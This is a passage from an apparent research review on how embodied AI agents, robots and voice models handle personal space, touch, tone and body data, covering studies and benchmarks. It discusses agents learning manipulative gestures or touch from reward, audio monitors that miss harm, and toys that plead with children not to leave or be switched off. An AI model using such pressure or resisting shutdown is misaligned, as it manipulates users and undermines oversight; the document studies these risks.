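Leaders were chosen at random, so the blending probably caused these differences, though 21 pairs is a small sample. Followers may have held back because their own bodies did not move quite as they intended, or leaders may have grown more confident because their partners seemed to move along with them, as in ordinary mimicry. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it compared leaders only with followers, not with pairs whose movements stayed separate. The researchers have since dropped the shift in position from their next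 design because it could cause motion sickness, which suggests that people may feel such a change even if they can't identify it.

Koseki and colleagues (2025) tested a similar technique and got different results. Liu and colleagues report that Koseki's participants did not notice when a partner's movements made up 25% of their avatar's motion, but the blend did not significantly increase closeness or trust. Those participants did physical tasks such as group exercises and reaching for targets, whereas Liu and colleagues' pairs talked and argued.

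The two studies can both be right, because a person can talk less without coming to like or trust their partner more. Monitoring that relies on trust surveys could therefore miss software that changes who dominates a discussion. A transcript would show that one person spoke more but not why, and because talkative people are common, a reviewer would have little reason to investigate.

All the leaders in Liu and colleagues' experiment were human, so applying the result to AI agents is an inference. They did not know that they were leading, and they didn't choose their gestures to influence anyone. An agent whose movements shaped a user's avatar could learn which gestures made that user talk less or agree sooner. It would need access to the software that draws the user's body, which a company running both the agent and the virtual world could give it. (Liu and colleagues call for strict limits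 on blending and a way for users to opt out.)

The effect might be weaker with an AI leader, since Fox and colleagues found in their analysis that people responded more strongly to a virtual figure when they believed a person controlled it. But Zhou and colleagues found that people move in time with agents about as readily as with humans, which suggests the effect might not be weaker. An experiment could test this by replacing the human leader with a virtual agent and telling only half the followers that the leader was an agent.

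## Experiments on personal space, touch and body data

A headset tracks a person's movements, so software can copy them and measure how far the person stands from a virtual figure. Researchers have used such measurements since the early 2000s to study when a virtual figure comes too close. An agent can also violate someone's boundaries by touching them, if it controls a robot, or through the data that robots and headsets collect about people's bodies.

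### How close people let an agent come

In *Interpersonal distance in immersive virtual environments*, Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) had people move around a virtual room where a virtual human stood. People kept further from its front than from its back, and they gave a virtual agent more space when it met their gaze. In a second experiment, the virtual human walked toward people and entered their personal space. People moved furthest away when they believed a computer controlled it. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' finding that people adjust their distance to agents much as they do to humans, perhaps because a figure that walks into someone is more alarming than one that stands still.

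Those virtual humans were simple figures, but *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (Connolly, Buck and colleagues, 2025) used agents that could talk. Seventy students asked virtual gallery assistants, which ran partly on a language model, for a fact about a painting. The students talked to an assistant from an average of 152 cm away when they had walked up to it, and from 131 cm when they had teleported by pointing a controller at a spot and appearing there.

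Participants probably didn't want to be closer to the assistant when they teleported. They found it harder to get into position that way and worried more about colliding with the assistant (4.1 versus 2.7 on a seven-point scale). Connolly and colleagues suggest that teleporting makes distances harder to judge. An agent that assumed people liked the distance they chose could therefore learn to stand about 20 cm too close.

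Women stood further from the assistants than men did (154 cm against 136 cm), but all the assistants looked female, so the result may not apply to other assistants. The paper reports standard deviations of about 4 cm, but its test results imply roughly 35 cm, so a decimal point may be misplaced. If the larger figure is right, a randomly chosen man would stand further away than a randomly chosen woman more than a third of the time, and an agent that set its distance by a person's apparent gender would often get it wrong.

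Distance and gaze also affect each other. Yee, Bailenson and colleagues found that human-controlled avatars in the online world Second Life looked at each other less when they stood closer together. Mumm and Mutlu (2011), in *Human-Robot Proxemics*, found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 60 people and a robot that was either likeable or unlikeable. People who disliked the robot stood further away when it looked at them more, while those who liked it kept the same distance however much it looked at them. Eye contact that a designer adds to make a robot friendlier can therefore feel like crowding to someone who already dislikes it.

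A robot's gaze can also have opposite effects on different people. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on Proxemic Behaviors in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested 30 people with a robot that pointed its head at either their face or their legs. Women wanted more distance when the head pointed at their face, while men wanted less. People who had owned pets or worked with robots let it come closer, perhaps because they were used to being near a body that moves by itself.

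The distance people prefer to keep from strangers varies across cultures. Sorokowska and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, asked nearly 9,000 people in 42 countries how close a stranger should come. National averages ranged from under 80 cm in Argentina to over 130 cm in Romania. The study was about human strangers, not robots, but its results make it unlikely that people in both countries would be comfortable with a robot that stops at the same distance from them.

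The task matters because it can give a robot a reason to come close. A robot has to come within arm's reach to hand someone a cup, but not to give directions. Size matters too, probably because a larger machine looks harder to stop and blocks more of a person's view. Students were less comfortable with Faber and colleagues' taller table than with the shorter one at the same distance.

Miller, DeVeaux and colleagues followed 232 people through eight weekly VR sessions and found that the same people stood further apart in larger virtual rooms and as the weeks went by. Pairs and groups also differed from one another in lasting ways, so an agent could learn something about a particular group, but it would have to keep updating what it had learned.

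How politely people behave is an imperfect guide to how politely they want an agent to behave. In *Impact of Immersiveness on Persuasiveness, Politeness, and Social Adherence in Human-Agent Interactions* (Zojaji, Steed and Peters, 2023), 66 people joined two virtual agents who stood talking. One agent invited them to its far side. In VR, the polite route around the pair took about 14 steps, and cutting between them took about 10. People in VR followed the norm of going around less than people who used a keyboard and screen. They may have wanted to walk less. They also found the agents less friendly than the keyboard users did, so they may have cared less about offending the agents. A robot trained to imitate the people in VR could learn to walk between two people who are talking.

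### When a robot touches someone

*Touched by a Robot* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which a robotic nurse wiped the forearms of 56 people. The robot told some of them that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. The movement was the same, but people responded significantly more favourably when they believed the purpose was cleaning. Most responses were positive in both groups, but everyone had volunteered for an experiment with a robot, and patients who had not chosen to meet one might react differently.

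A motor log would show no difference between the two groups, and a transcript would show only two harmless sentences. The groups reacted differently because the words changed what the touch meant. Cleaning an arm requires contact, so the person knows why the robot is touching them and can see whether it is doing the job. Comfort depends more on who offers it. A stroke on the arm implies that the robot cares, and a person who doesn't believe this has no other reason to accept the touch.

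The robot also warned some people before it touched them. The researchers expected this to help, but people tended to respond better without a warning, although the result was inconclusive. This may be because the warning announced the contact without offering a way to refuse it. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a question that gave them a choice, such as "May I clean your arm?"

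Touch can also change what people do. In *Effect of Robot's Active Touch on People's Motivation* (2011), Nakagawa and colleagues had a robot ask people to do a monotonous task. People worked longer and did more of it when the robot touched them. In Hoffmann and Krämer's *The Persuasive Power of Robot Touch* (2021), 48 people had a counselling conversation with a robot, which touched some of them. Those it touched complied more often with its request.

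This could be useful in rehabilitation, where patients have to repeat dull exercises. But it might also keep patients going when they would otherwise have stopped because of pain. If a robot were rewarded for completed exercises, training could teach it to touch patients more often, just as the invented sales agent learned to lean in. A pat on the shoulder would then violate a boundary, even if it felt pleasant, unless the patient had agreed to that kind of encouragement.

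The same touch can reassure one person and offend another, depending on their relationship with whoever touches them, their past experience and whether they can stop it. A person who asks a robot for help out of a chair expects its hand on their back, but the same hand could frighten someone who didn't see the robot coming. A robot can use force sensors to keep its touch gentle in both cases, but the sensors can't detect whether the person welcomes it.

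### What movement reveals about a person

A VR system has to track the head and hands to work. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, tested how well the tracking data identifies people. They used recordings that 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music, had uploaded to a public leaderboard.

For each slice, the researchers summarised the position and rotation of the head and hands in the second before and the second after, using measures such as the highest, lowest and average values. They added details of the block and the cut. A model trained on five minutes of data per player picked the right player 94.33% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73.20% of the time from 10 seconds. Random guessing would succeed about once in 55,000 attempts. Movement supplied 73.9% of the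 information the model used, and fixed measurements such as height and arm length supplied 22.9%.

The game makes identification easier, because players repeat similar swings and develop a personal style. In *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied 183 people in VR classes, who mostly talked and built things together. Their model used only the speed and acceleration of the head and hands, so it could not simply learn each person's height.

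| Study | People to choose from | Movement used to identify them | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | 55,541 | 10 seconds, same game | 73% |
| Nair and colleagues | 55,541 | 100 seconds, same game | 94% |
| Miller and colleagues | 183 | About 5 minutes, same sessions as the training data | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues | 183 | About 5 minutes, later weeks | 49% |
| Miller and colleagues | 183 | Two later sessions of about 25 minutes | 78% |

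Changing the activity can reduce accuracy further. In *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025), accuracy fell below 30% when the researchers trained a model on one game and tested it on a very different one. But *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that reached 78.5% across five games. A company that runs many virtual worlds could probably recognise many returning visitors under new names, though less reliably than in the Beat Saber study.

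Movement also contains clues to personal traits. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players and trained models to sort them into two groups on each of 50 attributes. Guessing would be right half the time. The models were right 87% of the time about height, 78% about age, 69% about income, 63% about whether a player reported a mental disability and 58% about political orientation. (Rosenberg, who proposed the control loop, is a co-author of both Beat Saber studies.)

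The headline finding that models could infer more than 40 attributes needs some qualification. For measurements such as height, the researchers usually left out people near the middle, which made the groups easier to separate. Some results may also be indirect, since a model that detects age can guess marital status fairly well. The weakest results are of little use for judging an individual. As with the hypothetical detector of undue pressure, most alarms are false when the target is rare. At 63% accuracy, about five in six visitors flagged for a condition that affects 10% of people would not have it, so an agent that spoke more slowly to everyone it flagged would mostly be patronising people without the condition.

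A passing state such as hesitation may matter more for persuasion than a fixed trait. In *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Wen and Miller (2025) had 24 people answer two-choice questions in VR and then mark on a recording when they had been confused, hesitant or ready to answer. The best model for hesitation was right about 70% of the time when it had trained on earlier data from the same person, and 60% of the time with a new person. Human observers who watched recordings with the questions hidden were right 66% of the time. Always guessing "not hesitating" would have been right about 53% of the time.

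These figures allow a rough test of the invented sales agent, which won 46% of visitors by always leaning in and 50% by leaning in only when they hesitated. The 50% assumed perfect detection. If the agent detects hesitation and confidence with the same accuracy *a*, its acceptance rate is

0.36 + 0.14*a*

The agent would win 44.4% of visitors at 60% accuracy and 45.8% at 70%. Targeting works better than always leaning in only when accuracy is above about 71%. Head and hand movements alone would therefore give the agent little reason to target strangers, but accuracy for returning customers is close to that threshold. Voice and eye tracking might push accuracy above it.

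Research has focused more on identifying people than on detecting their cognitive or emotional states. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 62 papers on extracting private information from VR and similar motion data. Of these, 49 dealt with identification and only seven with cognitive or emotional states. Of 50 papers on defences, one tried to hide such states. Newer datasets may shift attention towards them. *MVRS* (2025), for instance, records body movement for emotion recognition, on the grounds that people control their bodies less deliberately than their faces.

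An agent can get this information without breaking into a headset. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that other users can record an avatar and recover its movement patterns from the picture, and a virtual agent in the same world could do the same. A robot has cameras, and people can be identified on video by how they walk, although distance and obstructions often spoil the recording. A robot close to people would avoid some of those problems, but it would usually see each person from fewer angles than a headset tracks.

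An agent needs to know where a person is to keep a respectful distance, so switching off its sensors would not solve the problem. The boundary therefore has to cover what the agent senses, what it infers and how long it keeps the data.

### Why a working robot can still violate a boundary

A robot may do exactly what its designers specified and still act in ways people don't accept. One that stops at 110 cm, as specified, may still crowd a nervous visitor, and one that wipes a patient's arm with perfect control may still offend the patient. These are alignment failures, because what is acceptable depends on facts about the person and the situation that the agent has to infer. If the first robot stopped at 40 cm instead, engineers would usually call it a bug, and they could compare the robot's position with the specification and repair it.

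The agent also gets poor evidence about whether it inferred people's preferences correctly. People put up with a crowded lift without complaining, and a patient may be reluctant to criticise a robot that the hospital chose. As Hall observed, people often can't explain why someone feels too close. Silence therefore can't count as approval, but learning software can easily treat it that way.

Suppose a reception robot tries two stopping distances with 1,000 visitors each and learns to choose the one that brings fewer complaints. The numbers are invented.

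| Stopping distance | Problem | Visitors affected | Share of them who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | Feeling crowded | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 120 cm | Difficulty hearing | 100 | 80% | 80 |

The robot would learn to stand at 60 cm, although three times as many visitors had a problem there. People readily say that they can't hear, but few tell a receptionist to move back. If the two problems are equally bad, more than 27% of the visitors who felt crowded would have to complain before the robot learned the better distance. Collecting more complaints of the same kind would only make the robot more confident in the wrong distance.

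Complaints work even less well for body data, because visitors have no reason to object if they don't know that an agent has recognised them or guessed that they are hesitating. A system that learned only from complaints would then get no signal against doing either. *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?* (2026) suggests that people may also treat VR motion data more casually than video of their walk, although the motion data can identify them just as well.

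An agent could look for discomfort in people's movements instead, since people step back when a virtual human walks into their space. But Urakami and Seaborn note that someone who moves away from a robot may be uninterested, afraid, surprised or finished with the conversation. Tracking these movements also means monitoring people's bodies more closely, which they may not want.

Surveying a random sample of visitors would correct part of the bias, because it would include people who would never have complained. A member of staff should probably ask the questions away from the robot, in case visitors are reluctant to criticize it in its presence. Even then, a survey of visitors would provide little information about patients in bed, who can't step back and may depend on the robot to bring them water.

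## Tests of the models that produce speech and movement

People's reactions suggest what an agent could gain by standing closer or softening its voice. To learn what current models do with a voice or a body, and whether other models could check them, researchers have to test the models themselves. Most of these tests date from 2026 and are benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that researchers give to many models.

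### Answering a child as if it were an adult

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice models take account of who is speaking, how and where. It has 22 tasks in English and Chinese. The wording is risky in some tasks, while in others only the sound gives a reason for caution, as when a child asks how to drill holes in a wall or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive off. The researchers tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-4o-Audio, Kimi-Audio, and two versions each of Qwen3-Omni and Mimo-Audio, one that reasons before it replies and one that does not.

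A reply to a sound-based safety task counted as aware only if it mentioned the cue, such as a child's voice or slurred speech, and then gave a warning or declined. Qwen3-Omni's replies met this standard for 0.5% of the requests in a child's voice, although the model identified the voice as a child's 90% of the time when the researchers asked. GPT-4o-Audio directly answered every request in a child's voice. It recognised slurred speech in 92.8% of cases but took the slurring into account in 2.7%.

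To find out whether the models lacked a suitable response, the researchers also wrote the cue into the request, for example by adding "The speaker is a child". Gemini-3-Pro, the best model overall, then did much better on most cues:

| Cue | Identified it when asked | Took it into account when audible | Took it into account when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
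| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Angry speaker | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Anger is different because better recognition of emotion in speech would not by itself fix the problem. The researchers expected a model to calm an angry person before explaining how to use a freshly sharpened knife, but Gemini-3-Pro usually failed to do so even when the request stated that the speaker was agitated.

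The identification scores may overstate the models' ability to recognize voices. Kimi-Audio and Mimo-Audio scored only about 1% on the question about a child's voice, which would be nearly impossible if half the recordings were of adults. The recordings were probably almost all of children, so a model that usually answered "child" would score well even if it couldn't tell the difference. Some of the failures could therefore be failures to recognize what was in the recordings after all.

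The researchers made the test easier by reminding every model that the speaker, the delivery and the background might matter, which ordinary users don't do. Most of the speech was synthetic, but when three adults recorded some of the same scripts, excluding those with children's voices or slurred speech, average scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. The benchmark does not include the full-duplex models that OpenAI introduced in 2026.

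Voice models also infer things that a speaker has not chosen to reveal. Gemini-3-Flash correctly guessed a speaker's income group from a short clip 51.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Qwen3-Omni declined 0.26% of such questions, and GPT-4o-Audio declined 44.7%. When two speakers described identical qualifications, most models usually preferred one of them instead of treating them as equal. This was partly because the question asked for a choice, but adding a neutral option raised the share of fair answers only from 2.8% to 14.3%.

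Assistants that see through a user's camera can also recognise a problem and fail to act on it. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) gave ten models first-person video along with harmful requests, and the models often identified the harm and helped anyway. How often they gave unsafe help also depended on who was at risk. Gemma 4 did so in 62.9% of cases where the user was at risk and 50.7% of cases where another person in view was.

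### Training a model to respond to tone

Training can close part of the gap. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) worked with the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it replies. On VoxSafeBench's safety tasks that depend on cues in the sound, the model took the cue into account 14.6% of the time without a reminder to listen for such cues and 29.0% with one. A reminder's effect can fade in a long conversation or when the model has other instructions to follow, so the researchers trained the model to behave without a reminder more as it did with one.

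For each recording, the model produced a reply without the reminder. The researchers then calculated, at each step of that reply, the probability the model would have given each possible next word if it had received the reminder. They trained the model to produce probabilities closer to these without the reminder. The method needs no human labels or example conversations, because the training targets come from the model itself.

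After training on 1,000 recordings in which a child was either speaking or audible in the background, the model took cues into account 40.3% of the time without a reminder. Its scores on three tests of general ability changed by less than half a point. But the improvement was uneven. Awareness of a child in the background rose from 0% to 58.6%, and awareness of emotion rose from 0% to 55.6%, even though the training recordings did not target emotion. Awareness rose only from 6.1% to 18.4% when the child was the one speaking, and from 8.0% to 14.9% for slurred speech. A second model, MiMo-Audio, gained between one and three points on each of five tasks, so the method may depend heavily on what a model can already do.

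A model that responds to tone is safer for a frightened caller, but it could also put more pressure on a customer who sounds unsure. VoxSafeBench rewards models for responding cautiously to a cue and would not detect a model that exploits one. A text model also graded the open-ended replies, so the results cover the voice models' words but not their tone.

### Can a model judge tone?

A company could have people listen to its agent to check how it sounds, but it would need software to check millions of conversations. Researchers have started testing whether audio models could evaluate the speech.

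Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, made 24,000 dialogues from 100 harmless spoken ones by replacing one turn at a time with an unsafe one, such as harassment or deception, at five levels of severity. Six audio models rated the dialogues' safety from 0 to 1, using the transcript, the sound or both. Ivry and Watanabe measured sensitivity as the drop in average rating from the harmless originals, at the severity level where the drop was smallest.

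Llama, a text model, was the most sensitive judge in the main comparison. It scored 0.457 with perfect transcripts, while none of the three audio models reached 0.3. This makes sense because most of the harm was in the words. But Llama's score dropped to about 0.28 when it read transcripts from speech-recognition software that got only about 2% of the words wrong. A few transcription errors can therefore hide much of the evidence from a monitor that relies on transcripts.

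Two controls were meant to isolate tone. One held the text fixed, so a judge that read only the transcript could show no effect of delivery. The other reversed the sound in 160-millisecond slices, which makes words unintelligible but keeps their rhythm and loudness. Some audio judges still responded to delivery in the scrambled recordings, so they were using more than the words.

In Ivry and Watanabe's figures, every effect of tone that clearly differs from zero is negative. The few positive effects could be chance, although Ivry and Watanabe say that the sign differs between models and measures. At face value, hearing the delivery made some of these judges less sensitive to harm or worse at ranking its severity, and did not clearly improve any of them.

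*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) presents a test in which a judge that ignores tone of voice can only guess. Each item contains the same words spoken in two ways, such as angrily and sadly, and two replies from a voice assistant, each suited to one of the two deliveries.

Gemini-3-Pro was right 91.0% of the time when it heard both deliveries and had to match them to the replies, but only 65.3% of the time when it heard one, as it would when monitoring a real conversation. It was prompted to pay attention to emotion in both cases. People who heard one delivery did about as well (median 63%), so some of the recordings were probably ambiguous without a comparison.

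People were much better than the models at following longer conversations in which the user became frustrated at one of two points. The right reply depended on which of the assistant's failures had caused the frustration. The median person was right 90% of the time. When the models heard only one version of a conversation, none was right more than 54.5% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

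The researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. On some of the short items, Gemini-3-Pro named the emotion correctly and also chose the right reply when given the emotion in writing. On 26% of those items, it still chose the wrong reply when given the sound. This looks like the same problem as replying to a child as if to an adult.

Neither study asked a judge whether an agent's own tone put pressure on someone. That question is probably harder, since reviewers may disagree about the answer. Even if a judge were also right about pressure 65% of the time, nearly all its alarms would be false when pressure is as rare as in the earlier example of 10,000 conversations.

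### The same movement with a different meaning

A robot arm can hand a baby a toy or a knife with almost the same movement. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from pairs of scenes like this. The layout and required motion are kept as similar as possible within each pair, and only what makes the task dangerous is changed. For example, the robot might place a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop, or insert an object into a harmless slot or a power socket.

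Pairing the scenes helps show whether a robot that fails to hand over a knife held back or was just clumsy. If it can hand over the toy, clumsiness is a less likely explanation. The researchers also recorded how far each attempt got, including whether the robot "committed" by reaching a position where the harm was about to happen. On the socket task, counting only completed dangerous actions would have made a model called NORA look slightly safer than one called VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%), but NORA committed more often (62% against 46%).

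The researchers trained four vision-language-action models on demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at those tasks, they also got better at dangerous ones. In simulation, a model called π0 ended up completing 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, and it committed to the dangerous action 61% of the time.

The results were similar when π0 controlled a real arm and the researchers used harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for the baby. The figures below show how often π0 completed each version of a task before and after the researchers added examples of refusal to its training.

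| Task | Safe version, before | Dangerous version, before | Safe version, after | Dangerous version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

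In the examples of refusal, the arm began to approach and then returned to its resting position. These examples worked very well, but they came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the result doesn't show that π0 would refuse an unfamiliar hazard. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that were hard to tell apart, including the pair with the baby.

The researchers also tried leaving the robot model unchanged and having a separate vision-language model check the scene before the robot committed to an action. Averaged across types of hazard, the check caught 77% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the threats to property. Much of the knowledge the robots needed was therefore already in a model that could describe the scene, but training on safe demonstrations did not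 get the robots to apply it to their movements.

### Stopping partway

A robot can fail to complete a task without having refused it. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight robot models instructions with a false premise, such as a reference to an object missing from the scene. The models completed the original task less often than usual, by between 17 and 56 percentage points. In many failed attempts, however, the arm still approached the original target, and its early path stayed close to the usual one. The arm could therefore still move past a person standing next to the robot for no valid reason. Telling the models to check the premise first did not reliably help.

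Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, examined what happens when a forbidden action is already under way. They used several existing methods to train robot models not to perform a particular task, such as turning on a stove. Some of these models left the stove off when they controlled the simulated robot from the beginning. But when one of them took over from the original model halfway through the task, it turned the stove on every time. Other models left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

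In their own method, the researchers changed the demonstrations of the forbidden task so that the correct action at every stage was to keep the arm still and the grip unchanged. They mixed these with ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks so that the robot would not learn to freeze all the time. Averaged over three groups of simulated tasks, completion of the forbidden task after a takeover fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and the researchers recorded no drops or other physical incidents. Training based on HazardArena's idea of returning to a resting position left completion at 11.6% and incidents at 4.1%. In the two groups with detailed results, the robot still succeeded at 96.9% and 93.1% of its permitted tasks.

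Holding still is not always safe. For example, a robot arm pressing on someone's hand should let go, and a robot helping a patient out of a chair should keep supporting them until they are steady. The researchers applied the method only to tasks where they had first checked that holding still was safe. The method also builds a ban on one task into the model in advance, which is different from obeying a supervisor who shouts "stop" during an action nobody had thought to forbid.

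### Distance, staring and interruption

These robot benchmarks mainly cover physical hazards and impossible instructions. A robot could pass all of them and still stand over a patient, stare at visitors or interrupt a conversation.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to such behaviour with 5,559 questions about social norms in first-person video. The questions cover what a person in the scene should do, but not when to leave people alone. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added that topic and tested 45 models on 8,000 questions about 357 clips, many filmed in shops and workplaces. At various moments, a model receives only the clip up to that point and answers questions about what someone is attending to, what they want and how the person wearing the camera should respond. After the exchange, the model judges whether people kept a suitable distance and behaved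 and spoke politely.

Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 93.6% on questions about what people were attending to and how they appeared. Models were much worse at waiting for enough evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol guessed what someone wanted 57% of the time when the video did not yet show it, and an agent that acts on such guesses will tend to interrupt. Longer reasoning made this premature guessing worse in the three models that the researchers compared.

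No model chose a completely correct reaction in more than 14.7% of cases. To do so, it had to be right about whether to step in, what kind of action to take and exactly what to do or say. Several models scored 14.4%, and their other results are exactly what a model would get by never stepping in, if that were the right choice in 14.4% of cases. The best model was therefore hardly better than one that never steps in, and many of the more active models did worse.

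The highest score for judging etiquette after the event was 92.3%, but violations are rare in the clips, so a model could score well by approving nearly everything. On a separate measure of how well models detect violations, the best score was 0.589 out of 1, which makes them a poor basis for an automatic check on whether a robot stood too close.

In both benchmarks, models answer questions about behaviour, and no person meets an agent with a body. This matters because, in HazardArena, one kind of model recognised the danger in many actions that another kind carried out.

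### A virtual shop assistant, and learning from reward

*From Vision to Interaction* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that most resembles the invented sales agent. In it, 12 models each control a virtual assistant in a clothes shop. The model sees the shop from the assistant's position and chooses where to walk, how far from a customer to stop, where to look, which gesture to make and what to say. Other AI models play the customers. Each customer has a score for its interest in each product and a score for its attitude to the assistant, which can change with the assistant's distance and responsiveness.

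Claude Opus 4.6 sold something to 62.5% of the customers, and the weakest model to 15.6%. In the researchers' examples, GPT-5 pushed the conversation toward a purchase, while Gemini-3-Pro took a low-pressure approach and followed what the customer was already looking at. In a second scenario, a group discussion, GPT-5 came second at getting its proposals adopted, although the other participants liked it least of all the models.

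The models often misread gaze. In the discussion, even the best one correctly identified whom or what someone was looking at only 53% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 33% of the time, and it once mistook a glance between two other participants for a look at itself. An assistant that makes such mistakes would have trouble using gaze to pick out hesitant customers, but it might also keep staring at people who had never looked at it.

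The researchers did not test the effects of words and movement separately, so a model's sales could have come entirely from what it said. The customers were also simulated. Ten people who imagined themselves in the customers' position gave attitude ratings that agreed fairly well with the software's (a correlation of 0.72), but agreeing about how a character feels is different from being persuaded in a shop.

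All 12 models followed instructions and did not learn from their sales. But agents can learn social gestures from reward, and by 2016 a robot had learned to shake hands that way. Xu, Qin and colleagues suggest that developers could use their virtual world to improve agents before deployment. It already calculates each customer's intention to buy throughout the conversation. If a developer used that number as the reward, the agent would be trained under the same conditions that taught the invented agent to lean in, but with simulated customers. A small penalty for worsening a customer's attitude might not prevent the same behavior, because GPT-5's results in the discussion suggest that an agent can get its way while people like it less.

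## What is reported about robots and avatars in use

The customers in the virtual clothes shop were simulated, but real people now live with AI toys and meet humanoid robots in shops and theme parks. Reports about these products show how they behave outside a laboratory but rarely establish why they behave that way.

### What people can buy or meet

Few humanoid robots are used as companions so far. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. At most 3% went to other uses, including homes, unless the firm counts some home robots as entertainment.

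However, members of the public are meeting more humanoid robots. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Counterpoint later counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, with most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and other public venues. That brought the year's total so far to over 38,000.

The firm Smart Analytics Global instead counted about 19,100 for the first half (GDN Online, 2026). The two counts differ mostly in their figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree. Neither count shows how many of the robots are in regular use or how many act without a human operator.

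The U1 is a companion humanoid that the Chinese company UBTech launched on 30 June 2026. Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, reports that it has silicone skin and 88 motorised joints and comes in a 183 cm male version and a 168 cm female version. Prices run from 119,800 yuan (about $17,650) to 990,000 yuan. Staff at the launch said that the U1 can converse and maintain eye contact, and that UBTech sells it only to adults.

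These descriptions come from the company, not from observations of the robot in someone's home. The U1 must be able to locate a face to maintain eye contact, but UBTech doesn't say what else it detects or how long it remembers a conversation. The "emotional AI" model runs on a chip inside the robot, and user data stays on the device. This protects the owner's privacy, but UBTech would have no central record from which to notice if the robot stares at people or leans toward them when they are upset.

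Smaller home robots are close to delivery. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) describes the Qiyuan Q1, an 88 cm companion robot whose weight was kept to 15 kg partly to make it safer around children and older people. An analyst at the bank UBS told the newspaper that homes remain a more distant market than factories.

AI toys are cheaper and easier to find. In November 2026, a coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Other companions exist only on a screen, such as Ani, an animated character that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its chatbot app in July 2025.

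### Toys that object when a child leaves

The best-documented case of an AI agent using its body to pressure a user involves a toy. For its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four AI toys and fully tested three. One was Miko 3, a small wheeled robot for children aged five to ten with an animated face on a screen. When a tester asked, "Can I go now?", Miko looked scared, put its hands on its face and moved its body from side to side as if shaking its head. It then replied, "Oh, that seems tough. What if you ask me to make a square?"

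At other times Miko used only words, as when it told one tester, "I would feel very sad if you went away". This statement would be at the top level of Babel and colleagues' scale of deception, because in it the robot claims to have feelings. When a tester said they wanted to play with their friends, Miko started a nursery rhyme video.

Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name, sometimes reacted in a similar way. It answered one goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. When a tester asked to turn it off, it replied, "Ah, already?", but told the tester to press the power button. This was much milder than Nao's plea to stay on. The third toy, a teddy bear called Kumma, did not object when testers left and reminded them that it would be there when they wanted to talk.

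It isn't clear what caused Miko's frightened face. A language model may have chosen it to suit the reply, software may have matched a stored expression to the word "tough", or a writer could have scripted the whole reaction. Miko may also have misheard the question, since the suggestion about a square doesn't answer it, and the robot sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game. The company's packaging and product page didn't identify the model it used. The cause affects how the problem can be fixed, because a company can delete a script, but a model might produce a similar reaction with different wording.

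Murray and colleagues say it is also unclear whether the nursery rhyme video was meant to draw children back. The robot may have taken "play" as a request for music.

Miko and Curio have a commercial reason to prolong play. Miko gave children "gems" for using it every day, and its suggested activities sometimes included videos that required a paid subscription. But the tests don't show that either company trained its toy to keep children from leaving. They also don't show how often the toys objected, since the testers reported only examples and the toys often gave different answers to the same question.

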